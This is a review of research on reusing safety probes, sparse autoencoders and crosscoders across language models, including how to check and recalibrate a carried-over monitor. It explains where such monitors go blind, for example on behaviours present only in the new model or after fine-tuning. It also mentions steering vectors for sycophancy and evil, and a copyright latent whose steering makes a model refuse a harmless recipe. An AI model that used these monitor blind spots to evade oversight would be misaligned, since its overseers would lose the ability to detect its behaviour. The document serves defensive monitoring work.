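Connecting ten models in pairs takes 90 maps, one in each direction for every pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connected each model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions through its own encoder and decoder. They trained the encoders and decoders of four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters so that the hidden states of all four could be reconstructed from a text's common vector. They then froze these and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its encoder and decoder. This training used unlabelled text, with the goals of matching the average of the four models' common vectors and reconstructing OLMo's hidden states. About 10,000 positions in text were enough to match identical texts across models nearly perfectly.

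Kim and colleagues trained nine probes in the common space on the first four models and applied them to OLMo unchanged. The average AUC was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models. Some tasks were too easy to test a monitor, though. The toxicity probe had to separate toxic comments from news articles, which it could do by recognising news. Separating harmful from harmless requests in a jailbreak dataset is a better test, and the probe for that task reached 0.970. On a bias task, the AUC fell from at least 0.956 on the original models to 0.853 on OLMo.

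The team also trained a single SAE in the common space. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, and this held for OLMo too. Joint training encourages some of this agreement, as it does with SharedSAE. However, replacing hidden states with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss two to six times as much as using a native SAE's reconstructions.

Tools built for one model can also be used on others through the interface. Kim and colleagues decoded other models' states into the space of Qwen2.5-7B, for which another team had trained a network that describes hidden states in words. A classifier using these descriptions identified which of the nine tasks a text came from 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 85% for OLMo. But a tool that works well on average can still fail on a particular concept. Most of OLMo's errors were on sentiment,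 where the classifier recognised only 6% of the texts, although the shared probe detected sentiment in OLMo well.

These results apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the map matched a text's hidden state in one model to the same text's hidden state in the other, out of 4,096 options. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates and less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Bakker and Louizos transferred probes between Mistral-7B and a Llama model, so failing this test doesn't mean that a model shares nothing useful. The sharp split may have a technical cause, such as extreme values in the hidden states.

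### Finding what only one model represents

A probe carried from model A to model B can detect only what A represents. It reads B's hidden state through a map that estimates A's state, so a change in B's state that the map sends to zero can't affect the probe's score. If A is Gemma-2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, and B is Gemma-2 9B, with 3,584, changes along at least 1,280 of B's dimensions have no effect on any such probe. Even when the widths are equal, the fitted map tends to ignore anything in B that doesn't help predict A's hidden states. A whole set of carried monitors could therefore miss a behaviour found only in B.

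A crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for two models, can help look for such differences. A latent belongs only to model A if it contributes nothing to reconstructing model B's hidden state. Ordinary training almost never produces such latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved 5% of their 131,072 latents for each model in advance and shared the other 90%. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's hidden state from the shared latents and that model's own.

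They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which occurred in only one of two simulated models. It found more of these 102 concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. They then trained it on 100 million matched positions from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared latents aligned the two models by using them to transfer a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. The vector came from a separate method, and its highest cosine with any latent's direction in Llama was only 0.38. They chose the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to the vector and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighted by the cosines in Llama. They then rescaled the average to the original vector's length and added it to Qwen's hidden states. Qwen flattered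 and agreed with the user much as Llama did when steered with the original vector. Vectors for evil and for hallucination also had similar effects in both models. The evidence is a set of example replies, so it doesn't establish how reliably the vectors transfer.

One of Qwen's reserved latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. One of Llama's latents concerned American exceptionalism, and adding its direction made Llama assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each latent, the Communist Party and American exceptionalism latents strongly affected their own model but had almost no effect when transferred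 to the other model.

A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, revealed a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't known about this difference. Adding the latent's direction made the model refuse even to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. Monitors reused from the DeepSeek model might well have missed this mechanism.

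Most of the reserved latents don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. For example, both models' reserved groups contain latents for hacking instructions, violence and sexual content. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar problem with crosscoders for a base model and its assistant version, where features supposedly exclusive to each model activate in similar contexts. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the 5% in advance, so it isn't an estimate of how much the models differ.

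Their test of exclusivity also has a weakness. They carried a latent's direction to the other model with a separately fitted affine map, steered both models, and had a language model compare the effects. If the effects were completely different, the latent received the highest exclusivity score. A Llama latent for floating islands received this score because steering made Llama describe such islands and made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so the map may have failed. Looking for a direction for islands in Qwen itself would help show whether the latent is exclusive to Llama or the map failed.

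The result also depends on the training run. The party latent appeared with all three seeds, but the American one appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that calling a latent exclusive is a claim about how a model represents a concept, not about whether it has the concept. Llama may encode just as much information about the party's positions without having a single direction for them. An apparently exclusive latent is therefore a reason to build and test a native monitor, but it doesn't prove that one carried over from another model would fail.

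### When to train a new monitor instead

Two large laboratories have published work on monitors trained on the hidden states of the model they guard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, even in the same model. This work informed probes that Google DeepMind now uses in its products. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes for a Claude model on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons.

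For monitors like these, training a new probe may be easier than transferring the old one. A request for bioweapon instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the developer can run the same labelled prompts through the new model and train a probe on its hidden states. Transferring the old probe is more useful when the labels depend on what each model does, such as whether it lied, or when the owner of the labelled data can't share it.

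Even updating a model can break its monitors, and switching to a new model is usually a bigger change. Duan kept four kinds of safety probe fixed while updating Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved to a different direction rather than disappeared. In a further test, realigning the updated model's hidden states without labels repaired all 111 damaged cases. Duan recommends checking every monitor after fine-tuning.

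### Checks for a carried monitor

The first check is whether the probe works on the source model with kinds of text it was not trained on. The texts used for the map or the anchors should then resemble those the monitor will process, in both format and topic. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score can reveal gaps without requiring labeled data.

The researcher also needs some labelled examples from the new model. With 100 harmful examples, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Training a native probe on similar examples gives a baseline. On GPT-OSS-20B, this baseline showed that the model had the information that the carried mathematics probe failed to detect. Random directions carried through the same map show how much of the result depends on the particular direction. A classifier that reads only the text shows whether hidden states are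 needed. In Kim and colleagues' data, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs identified the correct one of nine tasks 80% of the time.

A monitor moved to another model needs a new threshold even if its AUC is high, because AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks texts. Suppose the monitor has an AUC of 0.91 and all its scores are one standard deviation lower in the new model. With the old threshold, it would detect only 8% of harmful requests instead of 33%. If the scores were one standard deviation higher, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 9%. To reset the threshold, the researcher can run the monitor on ordinary requests and find the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 requests, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.4% and 1.6%, so 10,000 would be better.

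If the tool will also steer the model, the researcher has to test its effect on behaviour, because a map between two models can fit well and still not help the receiving model. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), by Zhang and Xin, mapped hidden states between two Pythia models with an R² of about 0.88, but inserting the mapped states did not improve the receiving model's performance on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The study covers only one pair of models and one insertion depth. A steering test should also compare a vector carried over from another model with random vectors of the same length, since Syed found that random vectors could have much of the same effect.

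All these tools need access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use them on models available only through an API. Developers of closed models could use them internally, but the evidence on reusing tools across models comes from open models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters. It is unknown whether reused monitors would work as well on the most capable closed models.
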